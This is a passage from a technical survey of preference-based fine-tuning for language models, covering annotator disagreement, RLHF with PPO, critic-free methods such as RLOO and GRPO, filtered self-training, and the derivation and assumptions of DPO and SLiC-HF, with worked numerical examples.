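| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix | about 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

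To build UltraMix, the team scored every answer with a reward model. In four of the five datasets, the reward model disagreed with the label on 20% to 30% of pairs. Dropping those pairs raised the average score for every dataset and both models, by between 0.5 and 1.5 points. The team also selected for clear prompts and added more math, code and instruction-following examples. UltraMix beat TuluDPO on six further models as well, with 30% less data.

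The comparison does not control for dataset size. Each main run made one pass through its dataset in batches of 128, so the model received about 2,100 updates from TuluDPO but only about 80 from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's low score may therefore reflect its small size. The researchers also made their HelpSteer2 pairs by averaging ratings, although the HelpSteer2 team had found that pairs converted from ratings worked relatively poorly.

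UltraMix's lead needs some discounting too. The team added the extra math, code and instruction-following data after an earlier version did poorly on those benchmarks, then reported results on the same benchmarks. The reward model they call independent had itself trained on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. And none of the 14 benchmarks asks whether anyone prefers the new model's answers, which is what preference data are supposed to improve. (For the six further models, the summary table and the detailed tables swap the results for UltraFeedback and the ORPO mix, so it is unclear which did better.)

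There is separate evidence that a smaller, better-chosen dataset can outperform a larger one. Guo and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback's prompts by preference variance, which is high when a model's own answers to a prompt differ a lot in quality. "Are you an AI assistant?" has low variance because the answers are all much alike. They proved that a prompt with low variance can produce only a small DPO update, and found that training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them. Ivison and colleagues had found in 2024 that the data mattered more than the choice between DPO and PPO.

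### When annotators disagree

All these datasets end up with one label per pair, as if there were one right answer. Suppose that 60% of people firmly prefer answer A and 40% firmly prefer answer B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their votes gives $\sigma(s_A - s_B) = 0.6$, so the gap between the scores is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The gap would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose A 60% of the time, so the scores can't show whether people disagree or are undecided.

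Training can then magnify the gap. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the best policy under the KL-penalized objective gives A with probability $\sigma(0.41/\beta)$. This probability is 60% when $\beta$ is 1 and 98% when $\beta$ is 0.1. In the second case, the 40% who prefer the other answer get it only 2% of the time.

Cleaning the data can hide the split before training begins. HelpSteer2-Preference kept the three closest votes on each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart or averaged out to a tie. This raised agreement between annotators from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Suppose the same rule were applied to the 60/40 public, with everyone voting "better" for their side. If five people vote, at least three will always agree, so the rule discards the dissenters and records a clear preference, which is for A in 68% of cases. If three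 people vote, the pair survives only when they are unanimous, and 77% of the surviving pairs favor A. Disagreement is also hard to predict. In the survey's analysis of HelpSteer3, the content of the two answers explained only about 10% of the variation in disagreement.

Mallows-DPO (2024), one of several proposed ways to account for disagreement among annotators, estimates how much opinion varies on each prompt and multiplies the gap between implicit rewards by a smaller factor where opinion varies more. If 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer response B, this weakens the push toward A early in training. But the method still assumes a single consensus ranking and treats the 40% as random deviation from it. If training ran to completion, the policy would have to favor A even more strongly to make up for the smaller factor.

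MaxMin-RLHF (2024) replaces the single score with a separate reward model for each group of annotators, grouped by their choices. It then trains the policy to maximize the reward of the worst-off group. If each group gives its favorite answer 1 and the other answer 0, the best policy offers A and B equally often. This holds even if the groups split 99 to 1, which some will consider fair and others absurd. The method is more attractive when a compromise exists. If both groups rate a third answer at 0.55, MaxMin-RLHF picks it, while maximizing the average reward still picks A, whose average is 0.6. However, Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group counts as worst off.

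Group robust preference optimization (2024) applies a similar idea to DPO, which uses no separate reward model. It gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. This avoids the problem of the missing zero, but it also gives extra weight to groups whose labels are merely noisy, since noise raises the loss too. When two groups want opposite things, the loss of the worse-off group is lowest if the policy stays at the reference model. The policy can satisfy both groups only if the prompt indicates which one is asking, which requires a dataset that records who cast each vote.

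## How does reinforcement learning from human feedback work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the first widely used way to improve language models with preference data, and many later methods are attempts to simplify it. Its first two steps, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and training a reward model, are ordinary supervised learning. The third step, training the policy to score well on that reward model, is harder because the policy has to learn from answers it has just generated, with only a score for each one as guidance.

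### The three steps in InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT made this sequence standard. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the model from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors.

1. **SFT.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
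2. **Reward model.** For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. Nine answers yield 36 pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch solved the problem.
3. **Policy training.** The policy answered about 31,000 further prompts, which had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy.

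The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training larger reward models could be unstable. In a test of generalization, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training data and 69.6% of those made by other labelers. Both figures are close to the rate at which labelers agreed with one another, about 73%.

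Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model 85% of the time over GPT-3, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behavior. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These results include the effect of SFT. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time, which is a better measure of what the reward model and PPO added.

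PPO also lowered scores on some standard benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pre-training updates into PPO training recovered much of the loss and hardly affected labelers' preferences. The name InstructGPT usually refers to the models trained with this mix.

### From a score to an update

Unlike SFT, the third step of RLHF has no correct answer to copy. REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, shows how to learn from a score alone. The score here is the reward minus the KL penalty:

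$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The gradient of the average reward, meaning the direction in which to change the parameters, is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The policy samples an answer, then training updates the policy as in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on that answer, but scales the update by the answer's reward. A negative reward reverses the update, making the answer less likely.

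This estimate is right on average but noisy. If every reward is positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, including the bad ones, and the better answers gain on the worse ones only over many samples. Rewards also vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answer. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) saw rewards from −14.25 to 7.25 within one small batch.

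The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, an estimate of the reward to expect on that prompt. The difference $R - b$ is the advantage, or how much better the answer did than expected. Subtracting a baseline does not bias the gradient, provided that $b$ does not depend on the sampled answer:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

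The algorithms below differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline.

### Proximal policy optimization

PPO trains a second network to supply it. This value network, or critic, reads the prompt and the answer so far and predicts the reward still to come. PPO treats each token as a separate action with its own reward:

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

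Each token's reward therefore includes its share of the KL penalty, and the last token's reward also includes the reward model's score. These rewards sum to $R(x,y)$.

The critic's predictions let PPO assign credit within an answer. Write $s_t$ for the prompt and the tokens before position $t$, and $V$ for the critic's prediction. The simplest estimate of a token's advantage is

$$\delta_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

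If the critic predicts 2.0 before a token and 1.5 after it, and the KL cost is negligible, the token's advantage is −0.5. PPO usually combines this estimate with those from later steps, using $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. When $\lambda$ is 0, the estimate relies heavily on the critic, so it varies less but includes the critic's errors. When $\lambda$ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the estimate becomes the reward that followed minus $V(s_t)$, which is noisier but unbiased.

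PPO typically uses each batch of answers for several updates, so it weights each token's advantage by the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version of the policy that wrote the answers. It also clips this ratio to limit the change:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

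If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it is 20% more likely than it was under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and one with a negative advantage gets none once it is 20% less likely. Because the formula takes a minimum, a token that has moved the wrong way still gets the full push. For example, a token with a negative advantage that has become 50% more likely is still pushed down. Li and colleagues print the formula with the advantage outside the minimum, which reverses the clipping for tokens with a negative advantage. Clipping restrains the policy within one batch, while the KL penalty restrains it over the whole run.

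PPO normally holds four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. The last two are frozen, but the policy and the critic are being trained, so they also need memory for gradients and optimizer state. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic and its training data took up 46% of GPU memory, and the reward model only 4%. The critic often starts as a copy of the reward model, as in InstructGPT and *Efficient RLHF* (2023). *What Broke & Why* points out that when the critic's predictions drift, the advantages drift too.

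### Dropping the value network

Li and colleagues argue that training a language model doesn't require a critic, the network that predicts the final score. Such a prediction is valuable in a game such as StarCraft II, where chance affects what happens next, rewards arrive along the way, and a match can take an hour. When a language model picks a token, it only adds that token to the text. The reward comes at the end, and finishing an answer takes seconds, so it is easier to finish the answer and score it than to train a large network to guess the score.

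In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument and treat the whole answer as one action. They also point out that PPO's safeguards suit policies that start out nearly random, whereas RLHF starts from a model that already writes well and puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step.

Four replacements for the critic are common:

- **REINFORCE with a moving average** uses the average reward over training so far. This costs almost nothing, but all prompts share one baseline.
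- **ReMax** generates a second answer by always taking the most probable token, and uses its reward: $b = r(x, y^{\text{greedy}})$. The baseline then suits the prompt, at the cost of one extra answer.
- **REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO)** samples $k$ answers and compares each with the average of the others.
- **Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each answer with the average of its whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation.

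The last two compute the advantage of answer $i$ as

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j \qquad\qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the size of GRPO's group. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the objective, where token $t$ of answer $i$ contributes

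$$J_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\,\big(u_{i,t} - \log u_{i,t} - 1\big)$$

GRPO adds up these terms over an answer's tokens, divides the sum by the answer's length, and averages the results over the group. Training maximizes that average. Here $u_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The expression $u - \log u - 1$ estimates the KL divergence and is never negative. It is 0 when both models give the token the same probability, 0.19 when the policy makes the token twice as likely as the reference model does, and 0.31 when it makes the token half as likely. As a side effect of dividing by length, each token in a bad 1,000-token answer is discouraged only a tenth as strongly as each token in a bad 100-token answer.

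*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and made only one update per batch. The policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same at that update, so the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect. This leaves REINFORCE with a group baseline, a rescaled advantage and a KL term. Lambert likewise concludes that GRPO differs from RLOO mainly in where it puts the KL penalty and whether it clips.

GRPO removes the critic, but *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced it, still scored answers with a learned reward model. Because GRPO later succeeded with checkable answers, people sometimes describe it as a way to do without a reward model, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) does. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) similarly describes RLOO, ReMax and GRPO as using rule-based rewards, although the papers that introduced ReMax and GRPO, and the one that brought RLOO to RLHF,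 all used learned reward models.

### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt, and the reward model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 6. Leaving the KL penalty aside, each method would multiply the update for each answer by these amounts:

| Method | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| ReMax, if the greedy answer scores 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
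| RLOO | −2.67 | −1.33 | 0 | 4 |
| GRPO | −1.07 | −0.53 | 0 | 1.60 |

For the best answer, RLOO takes the average of the other three, which is 2, and subtracts it from 6. GRPO subtracts the average of all four, which is 3, and divides by the standard deviation, about 1.87. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by three instead of four inside the square root, gives 1.39.)

RLOO's and GRPO's advantages are in the same proportions, so for a single prompt, dividing by the spread only changes the size of the step. The division matters when a batch contains several prompts. If a second prompt's answers score 2.98, 2.99, 3.00 and 3.03, RLOO's advantages are a hundred times smaller than the first prompt's, with only 0.04 for the best answer, while GRPO's are the same for both prompts.

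Dividing the reward by the spread of a prompt's scores keeps one prompt with widely spread scores from dominating the batch, and nobody has to retune the learning rate when the reward model's scale changes. But differences of a few hundredths in a learned reward are probably noise, and GRPO gives them as much weight as a real difference in quality. GRPO also weakens the KL penalty for prompts with such small differences, because it doesn't divide the penalty by the spread. The effective $\beta$ is therefore the chosen $\beta$ times the spread, which is 1.87 times the chosen value for the first prompt and 0.0187 times for the second.

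### The case against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues tested their argument on models of about 7 billion parameters, using Reddit summaries and the HH-RLHF dialogues. GPT-4 compared the outputs with the datasets' own summaries or preferred answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
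| PPO without clipping, with $\lambda = 1$ | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with a moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The version in the second row still has a learned baseline, yet it closes most of the gap between PPO and REINFORCE, so the critic's presence alone did little harm. Clipping doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since it affected less than 5% of the loss on average and removing it made little difference. The reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased, which suggests that the harm comes from relying on the critic's intermediate estimates.

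The PPO results may also understate what PPO can do. In the Llama dialogue experiment, its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO with four answers. That PPO run seems to have gone wrong, and it produced the largest gap in the table. The ten-point gap on summaries is more believable. RLOO outperforms REINFORCE but requires generating more answers for each prompt. No people judged the outputs, and the team did not study over-optimization.

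Li and colleagues found a much smaller difference in quality between ReMax and PPO. On 805 prompts, GPT-4 preferred ReMax to the SFT model 81.4% of the time and PPO to the SFT model 78.3% of the time, a gap that chance could explain. But ReMax used about 46% less GPU memory than PPO, and on four GPUs it finished a pass through the data in 1.8 hours, compared with 2.9 for PPO. Part of that speedup came from avoiding a slow workaround that PPO needed to fit in memory. With the same workaround, ReMax took 2.0 hours.

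The two teams seem to disagree about noise. Ahmadian and colleagues say it is not a practical concern when training starts from a good model, while Li and colleagues found that REINFORCE was unstable and performed poorly even on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. But Li and colleagues ran REINFORCE without a baseline, and Ahmadian and colleagues always used one. Together, the results suggest that training needs a baseline but not a critic. There is good evidence that dropping the critic saves memory without hurting quality, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned PPO.

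### Sampling, filtering and fine-tuning

A reward model is useful even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. This needs no further training and keeps the output distribution close to the original model's. No answer can become more than $n$ times as likely as before, and the KL divergence from the original model is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 3.6 nats for 100 answers. However, answering each query takes $n$ times as much computation, and the possible gain in average reward grows only with $\sqrt{\log n}$, according to a bound in *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023). Going from 8 answers to 32 therefore raises the bound by about 29%.

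Several methods pay this cost during training instead, by teaching the model to imitate its own best answers. Winata and colleagues call them "SFT-like".

**Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT)** repeats three steps. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and ordinary SFT trains the model on those. Only one model has to be in memory at a time. With 32 answers per prompt, Dong and colleagues raised the average reward of an SFT version of LLaMA-7B from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 and 2.16 for two PPO runs. On 100 prompts, human judges preferred RAFT to the first PPO run by 66 to 14, but to the second by only 44 to 32, with the rest tied. The comparison favored RAFT in one respect, because RAFT updated all the model's weights, while the team had to train PPO through a small set of added weights because memory was limited.

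**Reinforced self-training (ReST)** selects outputs by a reward threshold instead of a ranking. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) describes a "Grow" step that samples many outputs, followed by several "Improve" steps that fine-tune the model on those above a rising threshold, such as 0.7, then 0.8, then 0.9. One compute-intensive round of sampling therefore provides data for several rounds of training. On German-to-English translation, the average reward rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one Grow step and to 83.1 after two. PPO reached only 71.6, a suspiciously small gain for an algorithm that optimizes the reward directly.

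**SuperHF**, which Mukobi and colleagues proposed in 2023, runs a loop like RAFT's and adds a KL penalty to the fine-tuning loss. RAFT's KL penalty is optional and instead lowers an answer's reward before the ranking.

With the four answers above, RAFT would train only on the one that scored 6, while ReST with a threshold of 2.5 would train equally on the ones that scored 3 and 6. If all four scored below 2.5, RAFT would still train on the best of them, while ReST would skip the prompt. Unlike RLOO and GRPO, neither method directly trains the model to make bad answers less likely. This may be why RLOO learned more than RAFT from the same number of samples in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments. With two answers per prompt, RLOO won 61.3% of comparisons on average and RAFT won 56.1%. With four, RLOO won 61.9% and RAFT won 59.5%.

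Dong and colleagues expected RAFT to be robust to noisy rewards because it uses only their ranking. But when Ahmadian and colleagues added heavy noise to the rewards, RAFT's performance fell more than RLOO's. RAFT trains only on the top-ranked answer to each prompt, so noise that changes which answer ranks first changes all of its training data for that prompt.

**RRHF**, from Yuan and colleagues (2023), does learn from the worse answers. It computes the average log-probability per token of each answer, $p_i$, and penalizes the policy whenever a lower-scoring answer is the more probable one:

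$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \;-\; \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best},t} \mid x, y_{\text{best},<t})$$

The second term is SFT on the best answer. If $p$ is −1.0 for the answer that scored 3 and −1.2 for the one that scored 6, that pair adds 0.2 to the ranking term. The ranking term is zero once $p$ puts every pair in the same order as the scores. Only the order of the scores matters, so the loss would be the same if the best answer scored 60 instead of 6.

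A developer can train a model on filtered answers and then also use best-of-$n$ sampling. Gulcehre and colleagues found that their best ReST model needed fewer than 10 samples to match the original supervised model with 200. Developers can also combine filtering with reinforcement learning. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to select promising partial solutions to coding problems, then has the model write new endings and trains it on them with GRPO. This beat plain GRPO on several coding benchmarks.

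### Which algorithms recent models use

Developers of open-weight models have moved away from InstructGPT's recipe. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) with GRPO, using both learned reward models and checkable answers. It kept GRPO for DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025), using a reward model to score general tasks against written criteria. Google reports using an improved version of BOND for Gemma 3 (March 2025). BOND trains the policy to reproduce the results of best-of-$n$ sampling in a single attempt. The KL penalty has also become less common. Lambert notes that many developers turn it off when training models to reason, where a program can often check the answer.

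## How does direct preference optimization do without a reward model?

RLHF trains a reward model on preference data, then uses it to train the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model and uses the policy's own probabilities as scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) starts from the known result that the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution for any reward. It rearranges that solution so that every policy implies a reward, then fits the implied reward to preference pairs.

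### The derivation

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward $r(x,y)$. Maximizing the reward minus the KL penalty is the same as minimizing that quantity divided by $-\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, fixes that:

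$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

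Suppose again that a prompt has two answers with rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, and that the reference model picks each half the time. With $\beta = 1$, their weights are $0.5e^{1.2} = 1.66$ and $0.5e^{0.2} = 0.61$. These sum to $Z = 2.27$, so the best policy picks the first answer 73% of the time.

For real text, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it sums over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

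$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, the first term is 0.38 for one answer and −0.62 for the other, and adding $\log Z = 0.82$ recovers 1.2 and 0.2. Both answers get the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and fitting it to the judges' choices gives the DPO loss:

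$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This is the ordinary loss for a reward model, with the implicit reward $\hat r$ in place of a separate network's score. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the implicit reward can express every set of preferences that any Bradley-Terry reward could, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. The same cancellation works for rankings of several answers.

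Training needs only the policy and the reference model, and the policy never has to generate text. The software sums the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens under both models and computes the loss from these sums in a few lines of code.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen output and −3 for the rejected one. The policy then makes the chosen output about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model does, and the rejected output about a twentieth as likely. Multiplying the log-ratios by $\beta$ gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The predicted chance that a judge prefers the chosen output is $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 62%, and the loss is $-\log 0.62$, or about 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios are 0, so the prediction is 50% and the loss is about 0.69.

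The gradient shows what a training step does to this pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The step pushes the chosen output's probability up and the rejected one's down. The weight in front is the probability that the model gives to the wrong outcome: 0.38 for this pair, and 0.62 if the two log-ratios were the other way round. Pairs that the model orders wrongly therefore count most. (An appendix to the paper swaps the chosen and rejected outputs in this weight, which would favor the pairs that the model already gets right.)

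The reference model affects the gradient only through the weight, so nothing else in the loss limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. "Unlikelihood" training raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without this weight. On the summarization task, it produced long strings of the word "when".

A small $\beta$ only weakly restrains the model from moving away from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model predicts a 95% preference only when the gap between the log-ratios reaches 29, which means multiplying the reference model's odds of the chosen output over the rejected one by about 6 trillion. The loss depends only on this gap, so log-ratios of −5 for the chosen output and −10 for the rejected one give the same loss (0.47) as any other pair with a gap of 5, even though the chosen output has become less likely, an effect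 called likelihood displacement.

### What the equivalence assumes

Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF. This is true under four conditions, and what happens when one fails depends on which it is.

DPO assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges' preferences. If those preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function fits them. RLHF reward models usually make the same assumption, so if everything else were ideal, both methods would still arrive at the same policy, but it wouldn't reflect what the judges want.

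The data must also cover the outputs that matter. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that the equivalence requires the implicit reward to be right for every possible output, but training can at best make it right on average over outputs like those in the data. Suppose the best policy gives answer A a probability of 73% and answer B 27%, and a third answer, C, never appears in the data. A policy that gives A 0.73%, B 0.27% and C 99% has the same DPO loss, because the ratio between A and B hasn't changed.

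A third condition is that the model can express the best policy. Suppose the reference model picks equally often among three answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number $t$ and gives the answers probabilities in the proportions $1 : e^t : e^{2t}$, so it can never favor B over both of the others. With $\beta = 1$, the RLHF objective is highest at $t = 0$, where B has a probability of 33%. Now suppose 90% of the training pairs compare A with B, and the rest are split evenly between the other two comparisons. DPO mostly fits the A–B pairs and settles at about $t = 0.73$, which lowers B to 28% and raises C, which has a reward of 0, to 58%. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) treats this mismatch as a general problem for limited policies and derives a correction from how the RLHF objective behaves close to the reference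 model.

Finally, the equivalence is between the optima of the two methods, and DPO may not have one. Many datasets label each pair only once. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of $\beta$, so no margin is best. Liu and colleagues, in their survey of DPO, say that the reference model builds the KL constraint into the loss implicitly. Raheja and Pochhi add that the constraint holds only at the optimum, not during training. In practice, the result depends heavily on when the developer stops training.

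Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for a different condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They claim that the two methods agree only if the RLHF optimum makes every chosen output more likely than its rejected partner, which fails when the reference model strongly favors the rejected one. Their proof starts from the RLHF optimum and shows that slightly widening the margin on one pair lowers the DPO loss. But this works for any pair that always has the same label, whichever output the reference model favors, so the proof establishes a problem with one-sided labels rather than the proposed condition. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and the data record both outcomes in that proportion, the DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma$ of the margin is 0.73. The RLHF optimum has exactly the same margin, even if B remains the more likely answer.

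A bad reference model is still a practical problem. Yang and colleagues added an extra margin to the loss and started from deliberately misaligned reference models. In the mildest case, their method's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, was 27.6%, compared with 17.2% for DPO.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

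In the sentiment experiment, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier provided the true reward. The classifier also labeled the training data, which had six preference pairs for each of 25,000 openings. Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL distance from the reference model. It also beat a version of PPO trained on the true reward. This is more a sign that PPO optimized poorly than that DPO has a better objective, since the two methods share an objective and a perfect optimizer with the true reward could not do worse on it than DPO.

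For summarization, the team tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, with each method at its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

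In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO to PPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO 54% of the time when its prompt asked for a concise summary, but 47% of the time when the prompt didn't mention concision.

In the dialogue experiment, the team trained Pythia-2.8B on the HH-RLHF dialogues. No suitable supervised fine-tuned model existed, so they made a reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's preferred responses, and it did about as well as using a reward model to pick the best of 128 samples. But the team could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the untuned Pythia, so the experiment had no working PPO baseline and used best-of-128 as a rough substitute.

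The team barely tuned $\beta$, which was 0.5 for summarization and 0.1 by default. The results are good evidence that a much simpler method could compete with the PPO implementations of 2023, but they don't establish how DPO compares with a well-tuned PPO.

### SLiC-HF, the contemporary alternative

In the same month, researchers at Google published another way to train directly on pairs. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used the loss

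$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

The first term is a hinge loss, which becomes zero once the chosen output's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a margin $\delta$. The paper sets $\delta$ to 1, so the chosen output has to become $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely as the rejected one. The second term is SFT on a target text, which keeps the policy near its starting point without a reference model in memory.

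DPO measures how far each probability has moved from the reference model, while SLiC-HF compares the probabilities themselves. Longer texts nearly always have lower probabilities. If a long chosen summary starts with a log-probability of −60 and a short rejected one with −30, SLiC-HF's hinge term starts at 31, whereas DPO's margin starts at 0. Raheja and Pochhi leave out this difference because they write the SLiC-HF loss with reference-model ratios, which the original doesn't have. Winata and colleagues describe SLiC-HF mainly as ranking outputs by their similarity to reference texts, but the earlier SLiC did that. SLiC-HF uses human feedback (the "HF") instead.

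Zhao and colleagues tried two versions on the Reddit summaries. The direct version trains on the human-labeled pairs. The "sample-rank" version samples eight summaries from the SFT model and pairs them up using an 11-billion-parameter ranking model, so it depends on a separate model of preferences. That ranking model ranked the direct version's summaries above the human-written ones 83% of the time, compared with 86% for sample-rank and 45% for SFT. The sample-rank result is not a neutral evaluation, because the same ranking model helped train that policy.

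Human judges who saw four summaries of each of 100 posts also favored sample-rank, choosing its summary 73% of the time and the human-written one 13%. They preferred the 770-million-parameter sample-rank model to the 6-billion-parameter PPO model of Stiennon and colleagues 66% of the time. However, the sample-rank summaries were slightly longer, and the two models were about even at equal lengths.

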